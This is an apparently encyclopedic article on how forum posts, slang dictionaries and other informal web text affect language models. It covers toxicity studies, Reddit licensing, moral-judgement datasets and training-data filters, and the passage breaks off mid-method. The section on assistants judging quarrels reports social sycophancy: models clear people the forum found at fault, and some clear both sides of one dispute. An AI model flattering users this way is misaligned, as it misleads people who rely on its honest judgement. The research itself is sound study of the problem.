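# Forum posts, slang and other informal text in AI training data: effects on model behaviour, filtering and later correction

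## How informal text gets into a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns from an enormous amount of existing writing, including books, news and encyclopedias, but also a good deal of informal text such as forum threads, social media posts, slang dictionaries and meme sites. Researchers disagree about how the informal text affects a finished model and whether developers should remove, keep or rewrite it.

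Informal text was causing problems before today's models, around 2011, when Eric Brown, a research scientist at IBM, tried to teach slang to Watson, the question-answering computer that beat human opponents on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. Brown gave Watson the Urban Dictionary, a website where the public submits definitions of slang. Lev-Ram (2013) reported in *Teaching IBM’s Watson the meaning of ‘OMG’* that Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and that in tests it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 built a filter to stop the swearing and deleted the dictionary from Watson's memory.

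The Watson episode does not prove that slang makes a system behave badly. Lev-Ram also blames Wikipedia for some of Watson's bad habits, and does not trace the swear word to either source. The remedy would not work on current systems. Watson looked for answers in a store of documents, so engineers could remove the Urban Dictionary from it. A modern language model has no such store. Training spreads the influence of each text across billions of numbers inside the model, so engineers cannot simply remove one source afterwards.

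Informal text in training data may affect a model's tone, toxicity and norms. Tone is how the model addresses its reader, which can be stiff or casual, warm or sneering. A swear word in an answer is mostly a matter of tone. Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language, though in practice it means whatever a given automatic classifier scores as toxic. Norms are what the model treats as acceptable, such as which jokes are fair or how to reply to an insult. These effects can occur separately, since a model can swear in a kind and useful answer or recommend something cruel in polite language.

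### Register, dialect and slang

Arguments about informal text often run together several properties of language that linguists keep separate.

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives news, reviews and song lyrics as typical examples. One person may use several registers in a day, for example when writing a complaint to a landlord and joking in a group chat.

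A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, who use it in different situations. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is at work now. A sermon and a text message can both be in AAE, although their registers have little in common.

Slang consists of informal words and phrases that people use partly to show that they belong to a group. It changes quickly. *Learning to Explain Non-Standard English Words and Phrases* (Ni and Wang, 2017) cites a 2009 figure of more than 2,000 submissions a day to the Urban Dictionary. A single forum comment may be casual in register, written in African American English (AAE) and full of slang, and a program that sorts text works only from the characters.

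None of these properties makes a text hostile. The sentence "dude taht roflcopter was pretty loltastic!!1!", from data that Ni and Wang collected, is very casual but contains only praise. An invented sentence in the style of a pamphlet, "People of that faith lack the capacity for honest work and have no place in a civilised country", is hateful, although it has perfect spelling and grammar and no slang. A list of swear words would catch neither sentence, and a filter that favours polished prose could easily discard the harmless one and keep the hateful one.

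### Pretraining, post-training and the base model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer cuts a huge body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Pretraining thus lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus.

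That formula has no term for decency or quality, so the makeup of the corpus matters a great deal. A token from an insult counts as much as a token from an encyclopedia unless the developer has removed the insult beforehand or given its source less weight.

The formula also makes every prediction depend on context. Suppose a corpus holds both match reports and fan forums. The model should learn to predict ruder continuations of "the referee was" when the preceding lines resemble a forum than when they resemble a report. So a model can learn a register without using it everywhere. The objective alone doesn't determine how far habits learned in one context carry over to others, so this has to be tested empirically.

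Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions as if extending a forum thread. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two answers is better, or rewards for completing tasks.

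Commercial chatbot users normally interact only with the post-trained model. Experiments on a base model and on an assistant can therefore give different results for the same forum text without contradicting each other.

### Training on text and reading it live

Informal text can reach a model's answers through the pretraining corpus, fine-tuning data, or pages the model reads while answering. Only the first two are used in training, which changes the model's weights.

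Informal text enters a model least deliberately through the pretraining corpus. Most large corpora start from bulk copies of the web, such as those made by the nonprofit Common Crawl. These copies include forum posts without anyone having to select them, and the posts stay in the corpus unless a filter removes them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts that developers choose for a purpose. Ni and Wang gathered 421,000 Urban Dictionary entries from 1999 to 2014 and used 371,028 of them for training, which gave 907,624 pairs of an example sentence and a definition. They trained a network on these pairs to explain an unfamiliar expression in a given sentence. The network had no pretraining stage, so this was not fine-tuning in the strict sense, but the pairs have the same form as the example answers that developers use now. Their motive was close to Brown's at IBM. They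 cited a newspaper article on Watson's trouble with slang and agreed that machines should be cautious about producing such language, but argued that machines still need to understand and explain it.

In one of their printed samples, the network had to explain the misspelling "jelouse" in the sentence "danny is so jelouse of my work!" Urban Dictionary's definition, which the network had not seen in training, mocked people who spell the word that way as unintelligent. The network explained that the word describes a situation, "or a person who is a complete idiot". Nothing in the test sentence calls anyone an idiot, so the contempt presumably came from the many other definitions the network had trained on. This is a single hand-picked output from a model that is weak by current standards, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It does illustrate that a slang dictionary's definitions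 can be harmful even when its example sentences are harmless.

Informal text can also reach a language model through web search, without being used in training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks something and add the retrieved pages to the model's input. The pages influence that answer but don't change the model's weights. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run discussion forums, is a frequent source. *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports figures from the analytics company Profound for August 2024 to June 2025. In that period, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and the search assistant Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site, and ChatGPT cited only one site more often. These figures count citations in answers and don't measure how much Reddit text was used to train any model.

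Informal text can reach a language model through its training data or through web pages it reads while answering, and the two routes are easy to confuse. AI Overviews once produced a pizza recipe with glue in it, probably because of a page it had just read, since it composes its summaries from pages that the search engine retrieves for each query. CJR attributes the recipe to Reddit's prominence in training data instead. Preventing a repeat depends on the route, because cleaning the pretraining corpus would not keep a joke out of later search results, and a model would retain anything it had learned from a page in training even if that page were then blocked.

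### How much informal text there is

For most commercial models, outsiders can't measure the share of informal text. For open corpora they can, at least roughly. HPLT v2 is an open collection of web text in 193 languages, built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, and it comes with register labels for its documents. Myntti and colleagues, who used the labels to train small models on one register at a time, list how much English text each main label covers:

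| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
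| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Interactive discussion accounts for about 314 billion tokens, a little under half as many as informational description. It makes up 11% of the total across the nine labels, but this share is approximate because a document can carry several labels or none. Oddly, the paper lists 781 billion tokens for one subtype of informational description, more than for the whole class.

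An automatic classifier assigns the register labels, which record the situation a text belongs to rather than how casual it is. A forum thread about tax law may be entirely formal, while plenty of chatty writing appears in blogs and reviews, which are labelled as narrative or opinion. The count of 314 billion tokens therefore includes some formal text and misses some informal text, and the true amount of informal text is probably larger. The count can't be used to estimate hostile text, because the labels don't measure hostility.

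These counts also describe the corpus after duplicates were removed but before further cleaning. Myntti and colleagues chose that version because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than others. A developer who applies the usual filters may end up with a different mix of registers.

Reddit alone could supply more discussion than HPLT v2 contains. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) says the site has more than 27 billion posts and comments. If these averaged only 20 tokens each (an assumption made here for scale), they would total 540 billion tokens.

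### What developers disclose about forum data

Developers used to say more about where their training text came from than they do now. In 2019 OpenAI described WebText, the corpus for its model GPT-2. OpenAI relied on Reddit users to judge which web pages were worth reading. It collected pages they had linked to, and kept a link only if the post had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of net approval. WebText consisted of the linked pages, and OpenAI did not set out to collect Reddit users' own comments, though people sometimes describe GPT-2 as trained on Reddit.

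Google deliberately made conversation the largest single part of the training data for two language models it described in 2022 papers. The LaMDA paper reported that dialogue from public forums made up half of the pretraining data for that model, which was built for dialogue. The PaLM paper reported that social media conversations in many languages made up 50% of the 780-billion-token training set for PaLM, a larger general-purpose model. That is about 390 billion tokens, more than all the English interactive discussion in HPLT v2.

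Such breakdowns have since become rare for leading commercial models, and much of the public evidence now comes from contracts. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year. Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google to help train its AI* quotes Google as saying that the deal would help it to "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content, so the agreement covers live reading as well as training. OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit in May 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that the parties had not disclosed the price, which CJR estimates at around $70 million a year. Fortune also noted that Reddit had long been a popular source of training data, including for OpenAI's models.

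A licence shows that a company has access to the text and thinks it worth paying for, but not how many tokens went into pretraining, what the company filtered out first, or whether it uses the text mainly for search.

The market has grown more slowly than investors hoped. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21% on July 31, 2026, after the company announced results without a new licensing agreement. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that demand for the data extends beyond Google and OpenAI. Licensing is still a small business for Reddit; according to Fischer, all of its revenue outside advertising, including licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $847 million from advertisements.

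Reddit has been restricting free access to its content. In 2024 it began to block most automated crawlers. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had kept scraping the site after claiming to have stopped, and by August it had blocked the Internet Archive from most of its pages, according to CJR. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit planned to end its RSS feeds, which let outside programs follow new posts, on November 13, 2026, and public access to its programming interface in March 2027. In October the company added that it would move towards requiring visitors to log in, starting with tests outside the United States, while continuing to license its content.

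HPLT v2 draws on the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Open corpora built this way will probably contain a shrinking amount of recent Reddit text, while companies with a licence continue to receive it. Outside researchers will then be studying older forum posts than those used to train the largest commercial models.

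## What models pick up from forums and slang sites

### Toxic continuations from harmless openings

Around 2020 researchers began to measure how easily a base model produces abusive text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave models the first half of a sentence and scored the continuations with the Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

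The sentences came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, which made hostile material far more common than it is on the web, and cut each sentence in two. About 77,000 of the openings scored below 0.5 and counted as non-toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. One measure was the highest score among the 25, averaged over openings. The other was the share of openings for which at least one continuation reached 0.5:

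| Model | Text it learned from or imitated | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (small) | Web pages linked from Reddit | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Web text, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, set to web style | Web text | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia style | Wikipedia | 44% | 82% |

The 48% for GPT-2 is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, not the share of continuations that were toxic. If every opening carried the same risk *r* per continuation, then 1 − (1 − *r*)^25 = 0.48, which gives an *r* of about 2.6%. Some openings are riskier than others, so the true average must be higher, but the published rates aren't enough to work out how much higher.

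GPT-1 had the worst toxicity rates, although it was trained only on books. Gehman and colleagues attributed this to a high level of toxicity in those books. So a model can become abusive even if a developer removes all forum text from its training data.

*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a larger Google model, reused the same test and found that the toxicity of the continuation closely followed that of the prompt. In the original human sentences, the two halves were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). That correlation is a little lower than it would otherwise be because the sentences were chosen by their overall score, which guarantees some mild openings with harsh endings. Still, the pretraining objective should produce a model that follows its prompt this closely.

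Gehman and colleagues also audited the training text. Perspective scored 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus at 0.5 or above, against 2.1% in OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had blocked some offensive subreddits (Reddit forums). At least 63,000 documents found in both corpora had circulated on subreddits that Reddit later banned or put under quarantine, which restricts access. Users of one quarantined subreddit, r/The_Donald, had linked to more than 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents. The corpus holds the linked pages, not users' posts, so the audit is better evidence of what these communities read and shared than of how they talk.

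A further experiment in the same paper tests whether toxic documents cause toxic output, which an audit can't show. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents from OpenWebText. With no prompt, the original model had a 33% chance of producing something toxic within 25 attempts. This rose to 93% after training on the toxic documents and fell to 9% after training on the non-toxic ones. With non-toxic openings, the chance was 48% for the original model, 77% after the toxic documents and still 23% after the non-toxic ones. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from the extra text.

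All of these results depend on Perspective's scores. In spot checks, the authors' judgements agreed with those scores for 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. The rates also describe base models released between 2018 and 2020 completing half-sentences, so they can't be applied to a current assistant answering a question. Nobody will be able to repeat the test exactly, because Perspective's scores have changed over the years and the service closes at the end of 2026.

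### Why Reddit chatbots agreed with offensive comments

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with someone else's insult, even if its own reply contains no rude words. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. They had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit comment threads, each add a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers then labelled each comment in a thread as offensive or safe, and recorded whether it agreed with the comments before it.

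Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones. Both models were also more likely to agree with an offensive comment than with a safe one, by a factor of almost two.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it. For example, suppose 100 people read an offensive comment, and 10 approve of it and 90 don't. If four of the approving readers reply and six of the others do, 40% of the replies agree with the comment, although only 10% of the readers did. A model trained on the thread can't learn that silence was the usual response, because the thread contains the ten replies but no record of the 84 disapproving readers who didn't reply. Since a chatbot has to respond every time, it ends up imitating the minority who replied.

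This explanation is plausible, but it is a hypothesis that the paper doesn't test. Half of the threads came from subreddits already known for toxicity, where regulars may simply share the views in question. The stance labels are also unreliable, because agreement between crowdworkers was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and a reply counted as agreeing if just two of the five workers said so. An automated count over five million threads also found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with other comments, so the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

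DialoGPT's developers tried to prevent offensive replies by removing threads that contained offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced the model's profanity, but it still produced insults and replies that agreed with insults. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'.

Facebook trained its Blender chatbot on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on 5,000 polite conversations written by crowdworkers. The polite conversations improved its tone but, if anything, made it more likely to endorse offensive comments. Human judges compared it with DialoGPT and two modified versions of DialoGPT on 250 offensive threads. Blender was the least offensive of the four, with 13.6% of its replies judged offensive against 26% for plain DialoGPT. It also endorsed the offensive comment most often, in 26% of cases against DialoGPT's 21%,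 often with openers such as "I know right?"

### A model fine-tuned on 4chan

The best-known extreme case is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released in June 2022. He made it by fine-tuning the open base model GPT-J on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is notorious for racist and antisemitic posts. Kilcher also used the model to run bots on /pol/, where they posted thousands of messages in the board's usual style, including slurs. Hugging Face, the site that hosted the model, soon blocked downloads.

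Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan beat both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions to which many people believe a false answer. The benchmark rewards a model for not repeating popular misconceptions, and text by habitual contrarians might teach a general distrust of popular answers without teaching any facts. The result therefore doesn't show that 4chan text makes models honest. TruthfulQA also doesn't measure hostility, so a hostile model can still score well. The comparison lacked a control, such as a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on the same amount of text from a milder forum, so it's unclear whether the gain came from what 4chan users say or from training on a lot of casual argument of any kind. Experiments that add controlled amounts of 4chan text to pretraining provide better evidence.

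### Moral judgements taken from a forum

Forums also contain many explicit verdicts on other people's behaviour. On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with codes, mainly YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of over 7 million such verdicts.

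The larger part of *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) passes on this forum's morals. It matches 32,766 stories from the forum with 626,714 verdicts from its commenters, and keeps the full spread of votes for each story because many stories split opinion. The commenters blamed the other party in 54% of verdicts and the story's author in 30%.

Other datasets take only the situations from forums. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 60% were titles of posts on r/AmItheAsshole and r/confessions, and the rest came from short stories and an advice column. Paid crowdworkers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

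Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi to pass moral judgement on short descriptions of actions. They used 1.7 million judgements, most of them derived from the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101. Delphi predicted the right judgement for 92.8% of unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of web text, but it did poorly without explicit training for this task.

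Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that every source behind Delphi drew partly or wholly on Reddit, and that the annotators, where their backgrounds were known, were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. They argued that such a model can at best predict what that population would say. Jiang and colleagues largely concede this. They call the dataset a description of crowdworkers' values and don't endorse any particular judgement in it. The main disagreement is over whether a model can describe moral views without prescribing them. Talat and colleagues argue that it can't, because a system that answers "it's wrong" sets a norm, whatever its makers intended.

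The critics' point about Reddit needs a qualification. Reddit shaped which problems Delphi learned about, many of them involving roommates and weddings, but crowdworkers made the judgements in all of its sources, including the part of Scruples that it used.

When a dataset uses the forum's votes, it includes the voters' biases. *Controversy and Group Certainty* cites earlier research that found commenters judged male and older posters more harshly. A model that reproduced the verdicts perfectly would presumably reproduce this bias too.

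### Do current assistants judge like the forum?

If assistants simply absorbed the norms of the forums they were trained on, they should judge quarrels roughly as r/AmItheAsshole does. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that developers train models extensively on Reddit, including this forum. To keep models from repeating memorised threads, they used posts from the second half of 2024, had a model rewrite each one without the forum's jargon, and discarded every rewrite that the model still recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas. They then asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones, and compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

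The models' verdicts matched the forum's well when its users agreed with each other. On dilemmas that split the forum almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the forum's by about 34 percentage points on average. This was because the models tended to give the same answer repeatedly, usually that the behaviour was fine. The models also cited a narrower range of values in their reasons than people did. The ten most common values made up 82% of the values that models cited and 35% of those that people cited.

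Models are also more forgiving than forum users. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for what its creators call social sycophancy, tested models on posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said 42% of these people were not in the wrong, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports the same tendency in 11 widely used models on 2,000 such posts.

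The models may be right and the forum too harsh, so disagreement alone doesn't prove flattery. Self-contradiction is better evidence. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave newer assistants both sides of the same quarrel, once as told by the person whom the forum had cleared and once rewritten from the other party's point of view. An assistant that clears both narrators can't be applying a consistent standard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 82% of pairs through its programming interface and in 43% on its ordinary website. On most other comparisons, the consumer version was more sycophantic. Results from programming interfaces, which most studies use, are therefore a poor guide to what the public sees.

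Some measures of sycophancy also penalise good manners. ELEPHANT scores replies on whether they validate the user's feelings or soften criticism, as well as on their verdicts. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite top forum comments more courteously while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases but received much higher sycophancy scores. In a separate experiment, 200 people preferred the courteous versions, and rewriting raised their ratings of human comments by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale but their ratings of model replies by only 0.13. This criticism applies to the scores for tone and doesn't account for assistants that clear both parties to a quarrel.

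Together, these results make it hard to argue that training on a blunt forum makes an assistant blunt. The assistants were probably trained on many YTA verdicts, yet they typically err by being too kind to the person asking. Post-training is a likely reason. ELEPHANT examined human preference datasets used in post-training and found that they implicitly reward sycophantic replies. However, none of these studies isolates the forum's contribution, and a base model might judge quite differently.

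The forum's influence may also depend on whether a question looks like a forum post. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and on altered versions of them. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what random variation would produce. Retelling the story in the first or third person without the forum's special language changed 24.3%, although the underlying conflict stayed the same. This is consistent with models having learned different habits of judgement for different registers. But the retellings also changed the narrator's stance, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the loss of forum language.

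When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the structure of the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts from two versions of the test matched just 67.6% of the time. Any single figure for how closely a model agrees with the forum therefore depends partly on how the instructions were structured.

### Slang dictionaries

There is much less evidence on slang dictionaries, and most of it is about how well models understand slang. In *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022), Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues trained several models on about four million example sentences from Urban Dictionary, in some cases adding the much smaller Online Slang Dictionary. Some of the models were word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways end up close together. The embeddings picked up some slang, placing "lol"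 near "rofl" and "nvm" near "nevermind".

The team also trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from scratch on Urban Dictionary and compared it with the standard BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books. The slang-trained version was better at judging the sentiment of tweets (69.6% correct against 63.2%) and slightly better at spotting hate speech (79.5% against 77.4%), but slightly worse at spotting offensive language (75.5% against 77.8%). When the team had it complete a remark that a place was amazing, it predicted a full stop, while a version of BERT trained on 873 million tweets predicted "awesome". The tweet-trained version also beat the slang-trained one on all three tasks. Kolla and colleagues attribute the slang-trained version's weaker results to the small number of examples in each dictionary entry. With only a couple per entry, a given slang word appears three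 or four times in the whole dataset, which they consider too few for the model to learn how people use it.

A slang dictionary therefore seems to be a rather poor way to teach slang, at least to models of this kind. The experiment didn't test whether it teaches models to be rude, which is the question Brown's trouble with Watson raised. BERT doesn't hold conversations, and the team left out the dictionary's definitions, which contain much of its contempt. A test would need to compare how two chat models talk when they are identical except that only one was trained on Urban Dictionary. Meme sites would need the same kind of test.

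*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (Wu and Sun, 2025) shows that the slang of finished assistants differs greatly from the slang people use. It compares more than 58,000 slang usages invented by GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. Many of the human entries involved sex, money or swearing. When GPT-4o could choose its own meanings, its slang tended to be about energy, excitement, surprise and laughter. The words it invented had 2.6 meaningful parts on average, compared with 2.0 in the human ones. Wu and Sun suspect that post-training steers models away from anything offensive and towards cheerful topics, but they didn't test a base model, which might have produced much more offensive slang.

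## The case for removing hostile text before training

Gehman and colleagues made GPT-2 more abusive by training it further on toxic documents, and less abusive by training it further on clean ones. One remedy is to keep toxic documents out from the start. Supporters argue that a model can't repeat what it never learned, and that the fixes developers apply after pretraining are fragile.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *IF-GUIDE*. They call post-training reactive because the developer first lets the model learn abusive language and then trains the model not to use it. In their view, the abusive associations stay in the weights and can resurface in ordinary use or in response to a prompt designed to elicit them. Post-training also tends to need many human judgements, which are expensive to collect and which biased or malicious annotators can distort. Some developers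 apply the same reasoning to dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

It is hard to ensure that a language model never learns to write insults, because it can recombine what it has learned into insults that appear nowhere in its training text. Filtering should make insults less likely, but developers have to measure by how much. They also need automated tools to find the hostile text among billions of documents.

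### One forum post and four filters

Here is an invented reply on a bicycle repair forum: "lol yeah that bolt is a pain in the ass. soak it in oil overnight n itll come right off, dont give up". The reply is casual, friendly and useful, and contains one mild swear word. Whether it ends up in a training corpus depends on which filters the developer uses.

A word blocklist would delete it for containing "ass". When Google built C4, a web corpus for its T5 model, it dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. A forum thread is often a single page, so the other replies disappear too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran this list over Common Crawl pages, and "ass" was among its five most frequent matches. They also tried a list of hate speech terms, whose most frequent matches included "slave" but also the phrase "married to". The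 hateful pamphlet sentence quoted earlier would pass the C4 list.

A longer list of blocked words catches more hostile text but also deletes more harmless text. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes a filtered English web corpus, reports that the developers left out words likely to delete too much. The list still had 36,289 entries, and the developers added classifiers to catch what it missed.

A website blocklist filters pages by their address, regardless of the words on them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities. About 4.5 million of them are adult sites, so the list is mostly a pornography filter. Only 390 fall under hate and racism, although a single entry can remove an entire hostile forum. A bicycle forum would not be on the list, so the reply would stay in the data, as would a racist post on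 any unlisted forum. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73%. Some of the most frequent matches were harmless blogging platforms and pop culture sites, which the developers then took off the list.

A toxicity classifier scores the text itself. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled. One widely used set, from a public competition, has labels for toxic, severely toxic and obscene comments, threats, insults and identity-based hate. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer discards texts that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose the bicycle reply scores 0.3, which on Perspective's scale would mean a 30% chance that it is toxic. The developer would keep it with a threshold of 0.5 but discard it with a threshold of 0.2. The classifier is more likely than either blocklist to catch the pamphlet sentence, because it can learn patterns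 beyond single words.

To build a quality filter, the developer collects examples of good writing, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and drops pages that score low. The filter doesn't check for toxicity. If the examples come from Wikipedia, it will probably drop the bicycle reply because of its "lol" and missing apostrophes, but may well keep the pamphlet sentence. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested filters of this kind on sentences that mention named people. A filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences, but over 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. A filter modelled on web pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all the sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. In this sample, quality filtering slightly increased the proportion of flagged text. The flags are unreliable (some presumably came from "married to"), so the exact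 rates don't mean much, but the result gives little reason to expect a quality filter to remove hostility as well.

### What filtering achieved in 2021

Gehman and colleagues started from a model that had already seen toxic text. A cleaner test of "never learned" is to train from scratch on filtered text, which is what Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did at DeepMind. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (another word for weights) on C4, and then trained the same model on three filtered versions of C4. Perspective scored the documents, and the team removed those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They then repeated the RealToxicityPrompts test, counting the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25:

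| Documents removed | Share kept | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Loss is the average of −log *p* that pretraining minimises, so a lower loss means better prediction.

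Filtering clearly made the models' output less toxic, and human raters also judged it less toxic. For non-toxic openings, the 0.1 threshold achieved most of this benefit, and the model still predicted harmless text almost as well as the unfiltered one. The 0.05 threshold added little for these openings and made the model much worse at predicting text, about level with an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

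Even with the strictest filter, which removed every document that Perspective gave more than a 5% chance of being toxic, 17% of harmless openings and 41% of toxic ones led the model to produce at least one continuation that counted as toxic. Some of these were false alarms. When the filtering was strong, human raters agreed far less often with Perspective about continuations it scored above 0.75. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Very low scores on this test are therefore hard to interpret.

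These filters also removed a lot of harmless text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or above, but the mildest filter removed 15% of the corpus. By those scores, it discarded about 24 probably harmless documents for each probably toxic one.

On the most toxic documents, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.9, so the model gave each token about 40% as much probability on average. This is partly what the filter is for, but it also left the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. The F1 score of a small toxicity detector trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.78 to 0.73. F1 combines how much toxicity the detector catches with how often its alarms are right, and its maximum is 1. The drop would matter to a developer who wants a model to help moderate a forum.

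Welbl and colleagues also tried checking the output instead of filtering the training data. A separate classifier screened up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score. For non-toxic openings, this cut the rate from 44% to 5%, well below what any of the training filters achieved. Combining it with the strictest training filter brought the rate down to 1%. So in 2021 filtering the data was useful but not the most effective single measure. However, an output check needs a second model at every use, and it has no effect when someone runs the model without it.

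### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

If a long, useful thread contains one vicious comment, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the comment or discard the thread. IF-GUIDE, a method from Coalson and colleagues, instead looks for the individual tokens that contribute most to a model's toxicity.

It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Take an opening *p* and a toxic completion *c*. The influence of a training example *x* on that completion is approximately

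−∇log Pr(*c* | *p*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*)

The first gradient, ∇log Pr(*c* | *p*), is the direction of weight change that makes the toxic completion more likely. Training on *x* moves the weights along −∇*L*(*x*), which lowers the loss on *x*. The matrix *H*, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some weights than to others. If the corrected update from *x* would make the toxic completion more likely, the score is positive and *x* probably helped the model learn it. Computing *H*⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a language model, so the team uses an approximation.

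Their first attempt used these scores as an ordinary filter and didn't work well. They averaged the scores over many toxic completions, deleted the most influential documents and retrained a small model. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by a third but noticeably damaged the model's fluency. Many documents scored high because of punctuation and words like "the".

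IF-GUIDE therefore subtracts each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, so the influence of common words largely cancels out. It selects tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where they are most concentrated, and adds the tokens right next to them. It stops when it has selected 2% of the corpus.

The selected tokens stay in the training data, but training now pushes their probability down instead of up:

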